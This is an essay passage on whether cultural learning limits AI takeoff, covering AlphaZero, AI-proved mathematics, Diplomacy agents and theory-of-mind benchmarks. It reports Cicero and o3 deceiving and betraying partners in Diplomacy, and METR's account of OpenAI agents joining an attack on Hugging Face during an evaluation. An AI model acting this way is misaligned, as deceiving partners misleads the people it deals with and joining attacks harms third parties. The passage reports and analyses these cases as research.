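Henrich's main example is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians used about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had hundreds more. Bone tools became rarer over several thousand years and disappeared from the archaeological record about 3,500 years ago. Stone tools continued and improved a little, as the model predicts for an easier skill. Henrich estimates that the island had about 800 effective learners. He rejects the idea that the climate made complex tools unnecessary, because the people of Tierra del Fuego lived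 in a similar or harsher climate and made bone-tipped arrows in a 14-step process. Unlike the Tasmanians, they had stayed in contact with larger groups to the north.

*Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) rejects both the model and the example. The researchers argue that people in small societies learn mostly from their parents, and that the link between population and skill disappears if learners copy only their parents or whatever most people do. They also dispute that the Tasmanians lost their hardest skills. Bone points are the only artefact the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and making one took little more than breaking a bone and rubbing it on something rough. They continued to make woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which were harder to make, and kept a rich repertoire of songs, dances and stories.

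Vaesen and colleagues also found eight studies that compared population size with at least one rival explanation for how complex a society's culture is. Only two supported population size. Four of the other six linked complexity only to environmental risk, which suggests that people develop elaborate tools where a failed hunt is most dangerous.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016) reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the ethnographic studies actually show children learning from their parents and later switching to more successful people. The original equation already covers this case and needs only a little copying of successful people. They add that the relevant population is the people who share information, not those counted in a census. A tribe of 300 that trades constantly with its neighbours may belong to a network of thousands. Several laboratory experiments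 with invented tasks have also found that larger or better-connected groups accumulate more skill.

The distinction between a society's population and its network of contacts is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test on historical societies. Unless researchers measure contact between groups independently, they can explain away any small society with complex tools by supposing that it had more contact than anyone recorded. The laboratory results avoid this problem, but they cover a few sessions rather than thousands of years. The Tasmanian example now looks too uncertain to be strong evidence.

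Henrich's objection to the chimpanzee argument doesn't depend on population size affecting tools. Strain's men would have needed to know what the Cuna knew either way.

### Copying without loss

AI systems differ from human learners in the two ways that matter most to Henrich's model. A language model learns from a large part of the written record during training, whereas a child spends years learning a tiny fraction of it. Developers can also copy a trained model exactly, so its skills aren't lost because the last expert died before teaching anyone. The bottleneck that limited humans may therefore be absent.

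Exact copying doesn't produce progress by itself, though. In Henrich's model, perfect imitation makes both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ zero, so skill stays constant. Improvement requires copies that try different things. Suppose each of $N$ copies makes an independent attempt to improve a method, a typical attempt neither helps nor harms, and every copy then adopts the best result. The gain per round is $\beta(0.577+\ln N)$, which is about $7.5\beta$ for a thousand copies and $14.4\beta$ for a million, so a thousand times as many copies would less than double the gain. The gain could be even smaller, because copies of one model are likely to have similar ideas, which reduces $\beta$. The logarithm follows from Henrich's choice of curve and could be wrong for AI, but any realistic model has to account for copies that repeat one another's work.

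This result is closer to Yudkowsky's position than one might expect from an equation about collective brains. He ranks better-designed minds first, then larger or faster minds, then a greater number of minds.

People have drawn opposite conclusions about takeoff from the cultural explanation. On one reading, it removes a reason to expect a jump in AI capabilities. Human ancestors went from passing on almost nothing to passing on language and technology, and Vinding argues that a species can take such a "zero-to-one" step only once. Today's AI systems have already taken it, since they learn from human culture from the start of training. They can get better at using this recorded knowledge, but it grows only as fast as people and machines discover things.

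The same explanation can also be read as another reason to expect a jump. If better sharing of knowledge transformed one species of ape, much better sharing might transform AI. Yudkowsky asks whether humans are 99% of the way across the communication threshold or only 1%, and imagines thousands of Einsteins who could copy themselves and exchange complete skills. A surgeon can't give a colleague her skill in an afternoon, but if one AI system learned to do an operation, every copy might be able to do it the same day.

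He also gives the best objection to this, which is that the first 1% of sharing might bring most of the benefit, so perfect sharing would add comparatively little. He answers that printing came long after speech and writing, yet seems to have enabled larger gains than either. The example is suggestive, but many other things changed in the same centuries.

AI progress also depends on how well systems can share what they learn. Copying a model transfers whatever it learned in training, but what a copy learns later, while working on a task, has to be shared through notes or further training. If this is slow or unreliable, AI progress will look more like the progress of human science, with faster workers. A fast and reliable method could bring a sudden gain, possibly without any improvement in how well a single copy reasons.

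### Large models as cultural technologies

The cultural explanation can also be used to argue that current AI is not a mind competing with human minds. Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025) that large models are better understood as a new way of using information that other people have accumulated. They compare these models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price, for example, condenses what millions of buyers and sellers know about a product into one number. Prices changed how societies work, even though it makes no sense to compare their intelligence with a person's. On this view, the important questions about large models are who controls them, whom they benefit and whether they make culture more uniform.

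This account explains well why a system trained on text can write about law, cookery and chemistry without having practised any of them. It fits less well when the system itself adds to the record. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The company used its own models to make this estimate, and people still supervised the work.

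Farrell and colleagues could answer that markets produce new information too, and that programmers have always reused existing code. Henrich and Muthukrishna would agree that most human innovation is recombination. But if recombination counts as innovation when people do it, it should also count when a model does it. Comparing AI with writing and markets is still useful for thinking about its effects on society, but the comparison gives little reason to think that AI could not also be an agent that solves problems.

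An opinion article in The Conversation in February 2026 goes further. It argues that human intelligence is collective, so comparing AI with individuals is a category error, and that AI systems process information in isolation and do not cooperate. The first point is fair, because a model that beats any one lawyer has not surpassed the legal profession. The second is out of date. In August 2026, the AI evaluation organisation METR reported that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files during a cyber evaluation, and that about 700 of them had joined an attack on the company Hugging Face.

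### Chollet against an individual explosion

In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet uses culture to argue against the runaway self-improvement that Yudkowsky expects. He holds that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions. Improving the brain alone would therefore soon run into limits set by the rest of this system. He notes that most people with extremely high IQs don't solve extremely hard problems. Billions of people have lived, and none has designed an intelligence greater than their own, though civilisation might do so over many generations. Chollet thinks that a superhuman AI, like an individual person, would contribute to this process but couldn't run it alone.

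He adds that science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and methods, yet its progress has not exploded. In his view, research effort has grown exponentially while progress has been roughly linear, because each discovery is harder to make than the last and larger fields are harder to coordinate.

The weak step is comparing an AI system to one person. No person can be in a thousand laboratories at once or read everything in a field, but a company can run many copies of a model with the same library, tools and records. Such a system might work more like an institution than a brain, so the failure of individual geniuses to redesign themselves is little evidence about whether it could redesign itself. Chollet's argument about bottlenecks is stronger because it also applies to institutions. Experiments take time, chips require factories, and somebody has to decide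 which results are worth pursuing.

Evidence from 2026 shows some of these bottlenecks. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30% (described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026). In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 work on questions from unpublished research. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. The agents seem to have found it harder to judge what was worth concluding than to write the code, although two cases are too few to say how general this is.

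The rise in AI-led research at Anthropic took only six months, which is hard to reconcile with any confident version of Chollet's view. It doesn't confirm Yudkowsky's view either. The share of research led by AI passed through intermediate values, as Christiano would expect, and people were still choosing the goals. Yudkowsky has said that any takeoff would have precursors that look gradual in hindsight, so he would not count this as evidence against a later jump. Better evidence would be whether research speeds up in proportion to AI's share of the work, or whether the remaining human decisions and physical experiments limit it, as releases have limited the gains from faster coding.

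## Board games, mathematics and Diplomacy

In board games, one program has got far ahead of the civilisation around it, which Chollet doubted a single system could do. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, a program from the AI laboratory DeepMind that started with the rules of chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) and no examples of human play. After a few hours of training, it was stronger than Stockfish, a chess program far beyond any human player. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games and drew the rest. Chess programmers objected to the conditions, but in a longer match that DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games out of 1,000 and lost 6. It examined about 80,000 chess positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, so its advantage came from better judgement rather than more searching.

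AlphaZero learned by self-play, meaning it trained by playing against copies of itself. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. A search then uses these outputs to explore likely continuations, and the move it selects is usually better than the move the network rated most probable. AlphaZero plays both sides this way until the game ends. Training then shifts the network's probabilities towards the search's choices and its estimates towards the actual result, and the next game uses a slightly better network.

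Self-play resembles Humphrey's ratchet, in which rivals become harder to outwit as the average player improves, except that the program's only rival is a copy of itself. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) finds it surprising that one architecture could play all three games. It calls AlphaZero the first program that was both general and strong, though "general" here covers three board games.

### The minimax theorem

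Chess and Go are two-player zero-sum games, in which whatever one player gains the other loses. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 explains why a player can do well in such a game without knowing anything about the particular opponent:

$$\max_{x}\min_{y}\; x^{\top}Ay \;=\; \min_{y}\max_{x}\; x^{\top}Ay \;=\; v$$

- $A$ is a table of the first player's winnings for every pair of choices.
- $x$ and $y$ are the players' strategies, each a list of probabilities for the available choices.
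- $x^{\top}Ay$ is the first player's average winnings.
- $v$ is the value of the game.

The left side is the most the first player can guarantee, even against someone who knows $x$ and gives the best reply. The middle is the least the second player can hold her to. The two are equal by the theorem, so a first player who finds the right $x$ gets at least $v$ against any opponent.

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, choosing each option at random a third of the time guarantees an average of 0 against any opponent. Suppose the opponent plays rock 60% of the time and paper and scissors 20% each. Equal random play still averages 0, while a player who notices the habit and always plays paper averages 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 per round. But that player is now predictable and will lose every round if the opponent switches to scissors. Modelling the opponent can therefore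 increase winnings at some risk, but it isn't needed to guarantee an average of 0.

Chess is simpler in one respect, because both players see the whole board and take turns, so neither needs to randomise. A player still has to consider an opponent who always finds the best reply. A strategy that secures a given result against that opponent guarantees at least as good a result against any real one, even if they are tired or fond of the Sicilian Defence.

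The guarantee holds only for the exact solution, though, and self-play programs only approximate it. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program that had learned by self-play. Their program later won more than 97% of its games without playing Go well in general. It led KataGo into blunders with a method that a human expert could learn. So a player with a model of one particular opponent can beat that opponent, even a much stronger one, if it has a weakness.

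### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is a much richer domain than board games, and it now provides the strongest case for general problem-solving power. Like a checkmate, a proof works or fails regardless of what anyone thinks of it. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* gives this as a reason for AI's rapid progress in mathematics, because models can learn from their mistakes when answers are either right or wrong.

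In July 2025 the best AI system solved about 5% of FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest problems in a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the last problem no AI had solved.

Those problems had known answers, but the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for a smoothly moving fluid can break down, had been open for about 90 years. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a model more capable than Astra showed that the equations can break down, with the fluid's speed growing without limit in a finite time. On the order of 10,000 agents worked on the problem at once, exchanged 2.7 million messages and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started.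 OpenAI's staff gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem, moved agents from other problems when a related one was solved, and passed useful ideas between groups.

In October, OpenAI published more results from the same model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The release contained 722 manuscripts on 372 of the about 4,000 open problems OpenAI had posed. The average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. If so, most of these results did not need multiple agents. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating the claim as unverified until other people can run the model.

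Confidence in the proofs depends heavily on Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. People still have to check that the formal statement being proved matches the problem mathematicians meant. When OpenAI released the manuscripts, 127 of the 372 problems (34%) came with Lean code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) put the share at 42% in *On mass-produced math*. They noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, and that OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. They consider these corrections normal for frontier mathematics.

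A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes proof does not match the written paper (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, 2026). Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, so the result is probably right, but the paper does not reliably explain why.

Outsiders have checked another result more thoroughly. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the standard version of the hypothesis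 in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, and several separate checkers had accepted the proof.

Other claims have had less scrutiny. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result on the same day, but nobody outside their team had checked it, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. Five physicists have accepted OpenAI's proof of half of another famous problem, on the mathematical foundations of particle physics. However, Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they don't claim to fully understand the written version, which remained unpublished.

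Unlike AlphaZero, which started from the rules alone, these systems learned from human text and worked on problems that people chose. The physics proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and the Navier–Stokes agents could read a stored copy of the internet. On the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports that Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. The systems' reliance on human knowledge fits Henrich's account, and their power to solve problems with it fits Yudkowsky's.

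The systems have been much less successful at explaining their proofs. James Maynard of Oxford found it very difficult to gain any understanding from the Navier–Stokes paper, and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it "is not written for humans". To write a proof that people can follow, rather than one that merely passes a proof checker, an author has to judge which steps readers will find obvious and where they will get lost. The poor explanations are weak evidence that the models lack this ability, because rewarding a system for correct proofs does little to make its proofs readable. OpenAI has promised better exposition in future.

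Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest mathematical problems yet struggle to plan a wedding. Wedding planning has no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs, and much of its difficulty comes from dealing with the guests.

### Choosing a side of the road

Two drivers approach each other on a road with no markings. If both keep left or both keep right, they pass safely. Otherwise they collide. Neither side is better in itself, and the drivers want the same outcome. The chance that they match is:

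$$P(\text{match})=pq+(1-p)(1-q)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that one driver keeps left and $q$ is the probability that the other does. A solver that ignores its partner has no reason to prefer either side. If it tosses a coin, $p$ is ½ and it matches half the time, whatever $q$ is. A solver that knows its partner keeps left 90% of the time can always keep left and match 90% of the time. (Imitating the partner by also keeping left 90% of the time would be worse, since it gives 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%.)

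More computing power won't help the solver that ignores its partner, because the rules of the game don't determine which side of the road the partner will choose. "Everyone keeps left" and "everyone keeps right" are both equilibria, meaning that no driver gains by changing sides alone, but drivers who follow different equilibria crash. Two-player zero-sum games don't have this problem, because players who follow strategies from different equilibria still get the value of the game.

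Self-play can hide a program's inability to coordinate with people. If two copies of a driving program practise together, they will drift towards one side of the road, and each success will strengthen the habit until they never collide. Half of all training runs will end with both copies on the left and half with both on the right. Every run gets a perfect score in training, but half of the resulting programs would hit oncoming traffic in Britain, where people drive on the left.

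The missing information can be very simple. The solver could learn it by watching traffic for an hour, without knowing what the other driver believes or wants. So the example shows that some problems require facts about other agents, but not that using those facts requires a separate social ability.

### Diplomacy without talking

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players, each controlling a European power before the First World War, compete for territory. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. One army can rarely dislodge another without support from a third, and that support often has to come from a rival. In the full game, the players negotiate in private between turns, and their promises are not binding. Researchers began with "no-press" Diplomacy, which forbids messages.

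*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) introduced DORA, an agent that learned entirely by self-play. DORA became superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy, which is zero-sum. The seven-player game also requires shared conventions, like which side of the road to drive on. Two players might both gain by attacking a third, but they have to agree which unit attacks and which supports, and an agent used to one arrangement does badly among players who always use the other. DORA settled into a style of play that outside agents couldn't compete against, even those trained separately by the same method. The style depended on how training started, and some styles did far better than others against human-like players.

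*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) draws the general conclusion that in games involving cooperation, self-play alone can't guarantee good results with humans, even with infinite computing power. Its remedy was to keep the agent's planning close to what people actually do. A simplified version of the rule is:

$$\pi(a)\;\propto\;\tau(a)\,e^{u(a)/\lambda}$$

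- $a$ is a possible set of orders.
- $\tau(a)$ is the probability that a human player would give those orders, according to a model trained on human games.
- $u(a)$ is how well the planner expects the orders to turn out.
- $\lambda$ sets how strongly human habit limits the planner.
- $\pi(a)$ is the resulting probability of the orders.

Suppose people choose order A 90% of the time and order B 10%, but the planner assigns a value of 0.5 to A and 0.6 to B. With $\lambda=0.1$, the probability of B rises from 10% to 23%. With $\lambda=0.02$, it rises to 94%. The higher $\lambda$ is useful for predicting people, who improve on habit only a little, and the lower $\lambda$ is better for choosing the agent's own move.

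The researchers entered two versions of the resulting agent, Diplodocus, in a 200-game tournament with 62 human players, some of them experts. Both versions scored higher on average than any human who played more than two games. Diplodocus neither read nor sent messages, so a statistical model of human habits and good planning were enough for expert play.

### Cicero

In November 2022, Meta researchers described Cicero in *Science*, an agent that played the full game of Diplomacy, including negotiation. Cicero used the board and the conversation so far to predict what each player would probably do. A planner refined these predictions and chose Cicero's orders, along with the orders it would seek from a partner. A language model trained on messages from human games then wrote messages that fitted this plan, and filters removed nonsensical or strategically foolish ones.

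Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people who did not know that one of the players was a machine. Its average score was 25.8%, about twice its opponents' average of 12.4%, and it finished in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

Meta described Cicero as largely honest and helpful to the players it talked to. The language model learned mainly from messages that seemed truthful, and Cicero's messages were supposed to reflect the moves it was planning. Peter Park and colleagues disputed this in *AI deception* (2024). In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move against England in the North Sea. It then promised England support if anyone invaded there, and told Germany that England believed it.

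Some of Cicero's broken promises have a more innocent explanation. A message can match Cicero's plan when it is sent, but the planner can find a better move a turn later, and nothing in the design required it to stick to the earlier plan. That doesn't explain the England case, where Cicero made its deal with Germany before its promise to England. A system trained on honest messages can therefore still mislead people, because the planning that determines what it says is not required to be honest.

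In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues examined about two dozen more games between Cicero and humans. Cicero consistently outplayed people, but it was worse than they were at deceiving and persuading, and it won mainly through strategy. Diplodocus' success without messages supports this conclusion, though Cicero still needed to talk well enough for others to cooperate with it.

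### Language models in Diplomacy and Hanabi

General-purpose language models can now play Diplomacy without special training. In June 2025, Alex Duffy of the media company Every reported on games in which models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 negotiated with one another. OpenAI's o3 was the most successful, largely because it deceived the others. When Gemini was close to winning, o3 persuaded Opus to abandon Gemini by offering a four-way draw, which the contest's rules did not allow, and later betrayed Opus. The games were few and only between models, so they don't show how o3 would have done against experienced human negotiators.

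Hanabi, a card game in which the players share one score of up to 25, tests cooperation more strictly. Players can see everyone's cards except their own, and they can give only a few hints, each about the colour or number of a partner's cards. A player who hears that one of her cards is red should ask why her partner, who can see the card, used a scarce hint to tell her so. This is perspective taking in the strict sense, because the answer depends on what her partner can see and she cannot.

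Copies of a self-play agent can avoid much of this reasoning by developing a private code, in which "red" might mean "discard your oldest card". Such agents score close to 25 with their own copies but often fail with unfamiliar partners. In a 2021 experiment by Ho Chit Siu and colleagues, people scored no better with a learned partner than with a simple rule-following one, and they preferred the rule-following one.

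*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested 17 language models on Hanabi. The strongest averaged more than 15 points when the prompt included deductions about the cards, while experienced humans and specialist programs consistently score above 20. When different models played together, they scored between what each scored with copies of itself. The scores of self-play agents often collapse when agents with incompatible codes are paired. This probably doesn't happen to language models because they have all learned from human writing and so interpret hints in similar ways. The models tested were from 2025, and newer ones may well have narrowed the gap with humans.

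### When other agents are part of the problem

One way to tell whether a problem requires a model of others is to compare the best result a solver can guarantee knowing nothing about them with the best it could get if it knew what they would do. In chess against a perfect opponent, the two are the same. On the unmarked road, a driver can guarantee only a 50% chance of success, but would succeed 100% of the time knowing the partner's choice. A more intelligent partner doesn't close this gap, because two brilliant strangers can still pick different sides. Only information about each other, a shared convention or a chance to talk can close it.

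By this standard, finding a proof is like chess and explaining it is more like the road, since the best explanation depends on what the reader already knows. Many practical tasks contain both kinds of problem. A machine could work out the cheapest route for a new railway from maps and prices, but to get the railway built, it would have to predict which landowners will sell and how the first sale will affect what the others do.

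Predicting the other players in Diplomacy could require anything from a table of past behaviour to a detailed account of what each player knows and wants. Cicero used separate components for planning and conversation, whereas a language model like o3 handles both in one network. A machine can succeed at Diplomacy with either design.

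## Language models on tests of perspective taking

A language model like o3 must have learned to predict other Diplomacy players from the same general training that taught it to write code and solve equations. If general training reliably produces perspective taking, a machine that becomes superhuman at solving problems should also learn to deal with people. If perspective taking lags behind, the machine could be far better than people at mathematics and still misjudge what the person it is talking to knows. Researchers first tested language models for perspective taking with tasks that psychologists had designed for children.

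### The dispute over false beliefs

In early 2023, Michal Kosinski of Stanford University reported that language models could solve false-belief tasks like the story of Sally and her marble, although nobody had trained them to. The version he published in 2024 used 40 new tasks. A model got credit for a task only if it answered correctly in all eight variants, including some in which the character's belief was true. The oldest models solved none of the tasks, while GPT-4 solved 75%, about the same share as six-year-old children in earlier studies. Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged as a by-product of learning language.

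Tomer Ullman of Harvard University replied that GPT-3.5 failed when the stories were changed slightly. In one story, a character finds a bag that is full of popcorn but labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should believe it contains chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still answered that she believed it was chocolate. *ToMBench* (2024) compares this kind of success to that of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioner.

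James Strachan and colleagues (2024) gave a wider set of tests to GPT and Llama 2 models and to 1,907 people. GPT-4 did at least as well as people at understanding false beliefs and indirect requests, but it did badly at recognising a faux pas, such as a visitor insulting curtains that her friend has just bought. It recognised that the remark was hurtful but would not say whether the visitor knew the curtains were new. When the researchers asked which was more likely, it usually answered correctly, so its low score seems to reflect caution rather than a failure to understand. Llama 2 scored higher than people on the same test, but only because it tended to answer that the speaker didn't know, whatever the story implied, so its score overstated its understanding.

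### Nested beliefs

Newer tests include questions about what one person thinks another person thinks. "Where does Sally think the marble is?" is a first-order question, and "Where does Anne think Sally thinks it is?" is a second-order one. Robin Dunbar, who proposed the social brain hypothesis, co-authored the paper *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*.

Shanshan You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, object that a question can name many people without requiring anyone to keep track of many beliefs. If Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan all watch a cake go into the fridge together, "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" has the same answer as "Where is the cake?" They therefore count the separate events that a question depends on, which they call its effective order:

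$$r=\left|\{s_1,\dots,s_k\}\right|\le k$$

- $k$ is the number of beliefs the question names.
- $s_j$ is the event that settles the first $j$ beliefs in the chain.
- $r$ is the number of different events among them.

Suppose Ann and Ben both see a key go into a drawer. Ben leaves, and Ann moves the key to a jar. The question is "Where does Ann think Ben thinks the key is?" The move to the jar determines what Ann thinks, and the earlier event determines what she thinks Ben thinks, so $r=2$. Now suppose Ben was secretly watching through the window. The question "Where does Ben think Ann thinks Ben thinks the key is?" involves three beliefs, but the move to the jar determines both what Ben thinks and what he thinks Ann thinks, so the effective order is still 2.

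By this standard, only 2.5% of the fourth-order questions in Hi-ToM, an established test, are really fourth-order. For 85% of all its fourth-order questions, the right answer is also the answer to a simpler question or the object's actual location. In the test that Dunbar and his co-authors used, no question above the third level had full effective order, although that count relies on a language model's labels.

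The replacement test, HOPTOM, has 1,000 questions whose effective order matches the number of beliefs they name. The questions are based on 100 invented interactions, each written as both a story and a script. Models answer in their own words. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the models replied without extended thinking.

| | 1st order | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
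| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| People | 58.3 | 31.7 | 58.3 | 6.7 | 11.7 |

People did no better than the models at the higher orders, so low scores there are not evidence that a model lacks an ordinary human skill. Comparing these scores with GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect result on FrontierMath therefore does not show that social ability lags far behind. The table also does not show that models have overtaken people, because the human figures come from 20 participants who read three stories and could not look back at them.

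The scores also depend heavily on the format. When Claude Opus 5.5 could choose from seven options, its accuracy on 900 of the questions, including easier controls, rose from 34% to 92%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell from 36% to 30%. With a gap as large as Claude's, it is hard to say how good it is at perspective taking.

When Gemma 4 31B, a smaller open model, got fourth-order questions wrong, 75% of its answers would have been correct for a question with fewer nested beliefs. Shanshan You and colleagues blocked the model's access to one paragraph of the story at a time. For these errors, blocking the paragraph that settled the shorter question usually had the largest effect, while blocking the paragraph that settled the full question made almost no difference.

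The researchers also got around the problem by having a language model record who saw each event and who knew that they saw it. A short conventional program then works out the nested beliefs from this record. Average accuracy with this method was 70% at fourth order and 81% at fifth. When the researchers supplied correct records for the ten basic stories, the program answered all 90 questions correctly. Much of what looks like mind-reading in these questions is therefore keeping track of who saw what and who knew about it, which a program can do without any social experience.

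*Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, that a test of reasoning about beliefs should stay difficult even after the model has received a full record of what happened. For example, it might be hard to tell whether a friend believes an apology, even with a transcript of every word.

### Predicting and adapting

All these tests put the model in the position of a reader. In a live game, as *MINDGAMES* (2026) points out, it has to keep updating its beliefs about agents who are reasoning about it at the same time. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that most tests measure only "literal" theory of mind, the ability to predict what another agent will do. They call the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to that agent "functional" theory of mind, and measure it by regret:

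$$\text{regret per round}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r_t^{*}-r_t\right)$$

Here $T$ is the number of rounds, $r_t$ is what the agent won in round $t$, and $r_t^{*}$ is what it would have won with the best response to its partner. An agent that adapts perfectly has a regret of 0.

In the simplest example, Llama 2 70B played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. It predicted the opponent's next move correctly 96.8% of the time. If it had acted on its predictions, its regret would have been about 0.05 per round. Its actual regret was 0.97, almost exactly what it would have got by choosing at random. Random play is safe against any opponent, but it gains nothing from one this predictable. A simple program that counted past moves had a regret of 0.08. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the difference between predictions and actions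 the knowing-doing gap.

This is less clearly a failure of perspective taking. Riemer and colleagues also gave a newer model, Llama 3 70B, the opponent's actual next move, and its regret was still 0.24. The model no longer had to work out anything about the opponent. It only had to apply rules such as paper beats rock, so its trouble was with using information in general.

Results from a small version of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained for reasoning, support this interpretation. Its regret against the same kind of opponent was 0.07, although it predicted the opponent's move correctly only 64% of the time. When its partner's moves depended on what had happened before, its regret rose to 0.91. These are old models, and the newest ones would probably have no trouble with an opponent that always plays rock. The distinction between predicting moves and playing well is still useful, because a model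 could do well at either one without doing well at the other.

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder test of adapting. A persuader has to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal has three effects, and the target doesn't know four of the nine. The target will switch to the persuader's favourite if the persuader reveals two particular facts, but will prefer a different proposal if the persuader reveals everything. Success therefore depends on knowing what the target already knows and wants.

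In the first experiment, the target was a program that answered questions truthfully but never volunteered information, and changed its mind only when new facts gave it a reason to. OpenAI's o3 did very well when it could see what the target knew and valued, but no better than chance when it had to find out by asking. People did moderately well in both conditions. The earlier *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) found the same contrast with OpenAI's o1-preview, which easily beat people when it could see the target's mental states but did worse than them when it couldn't.

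The test distinguishes using information about a mind from recognising that one needs that information and seeking it out. People seem to seek it out without much prompting. Moore and colleagues attribute o3's failure to difficulty with multi-step planning, which is as much a general ability as a social one. In later experiments, however, o3 persuaded human targets better than people did, so it could evidently succeed by other means.

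*Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether raising a model's score on theory-of-mind tests makes it better to work with. The study applied four techniques that raise these scores to GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. None significantly improved the models' work with simulated users on mathematics, code or documents, and one lowered Llama's score on physics questions by 6.6 points. Some made the models' replies in counselling conversations slightly better, but in a study with 100 people the improvements were often too small for users to notice. This suggests that a model can score higher by learning the test, without becoming more useful. However, both models are dated, and simulated users may not misunderstand things the way real users do.

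### Training for reasoning

Developers have made models much better at mathematics by training them to reason at length before answering. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models to see whether this training also helps with theory of mind. Reasoning models did better on one test, worse on another and mostly worse on a third, Hi-ToM, where o3's accuracy fell from 84% to 69% as the researchers increased its reasoning effort. They conclude that social reasoning needs abilities of its own that training for mathematics and code doesn't provide.

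There are reasons to doubt this. The researchers limited answers to 2,048 tokens, or roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English, where they could. DeepSeek-R1's errors on Hi-ToM were concentrated at about that length, so the limit may have cut off some of those answers. Hi-ToM's answer key is also faulty. Each of its 600 questions appears in two formats, and Shanshan You and colleagues found that 138 questions have different "correct" answers in the two formats. Most of these are higher-order questions, where long reasoning did the most harm.

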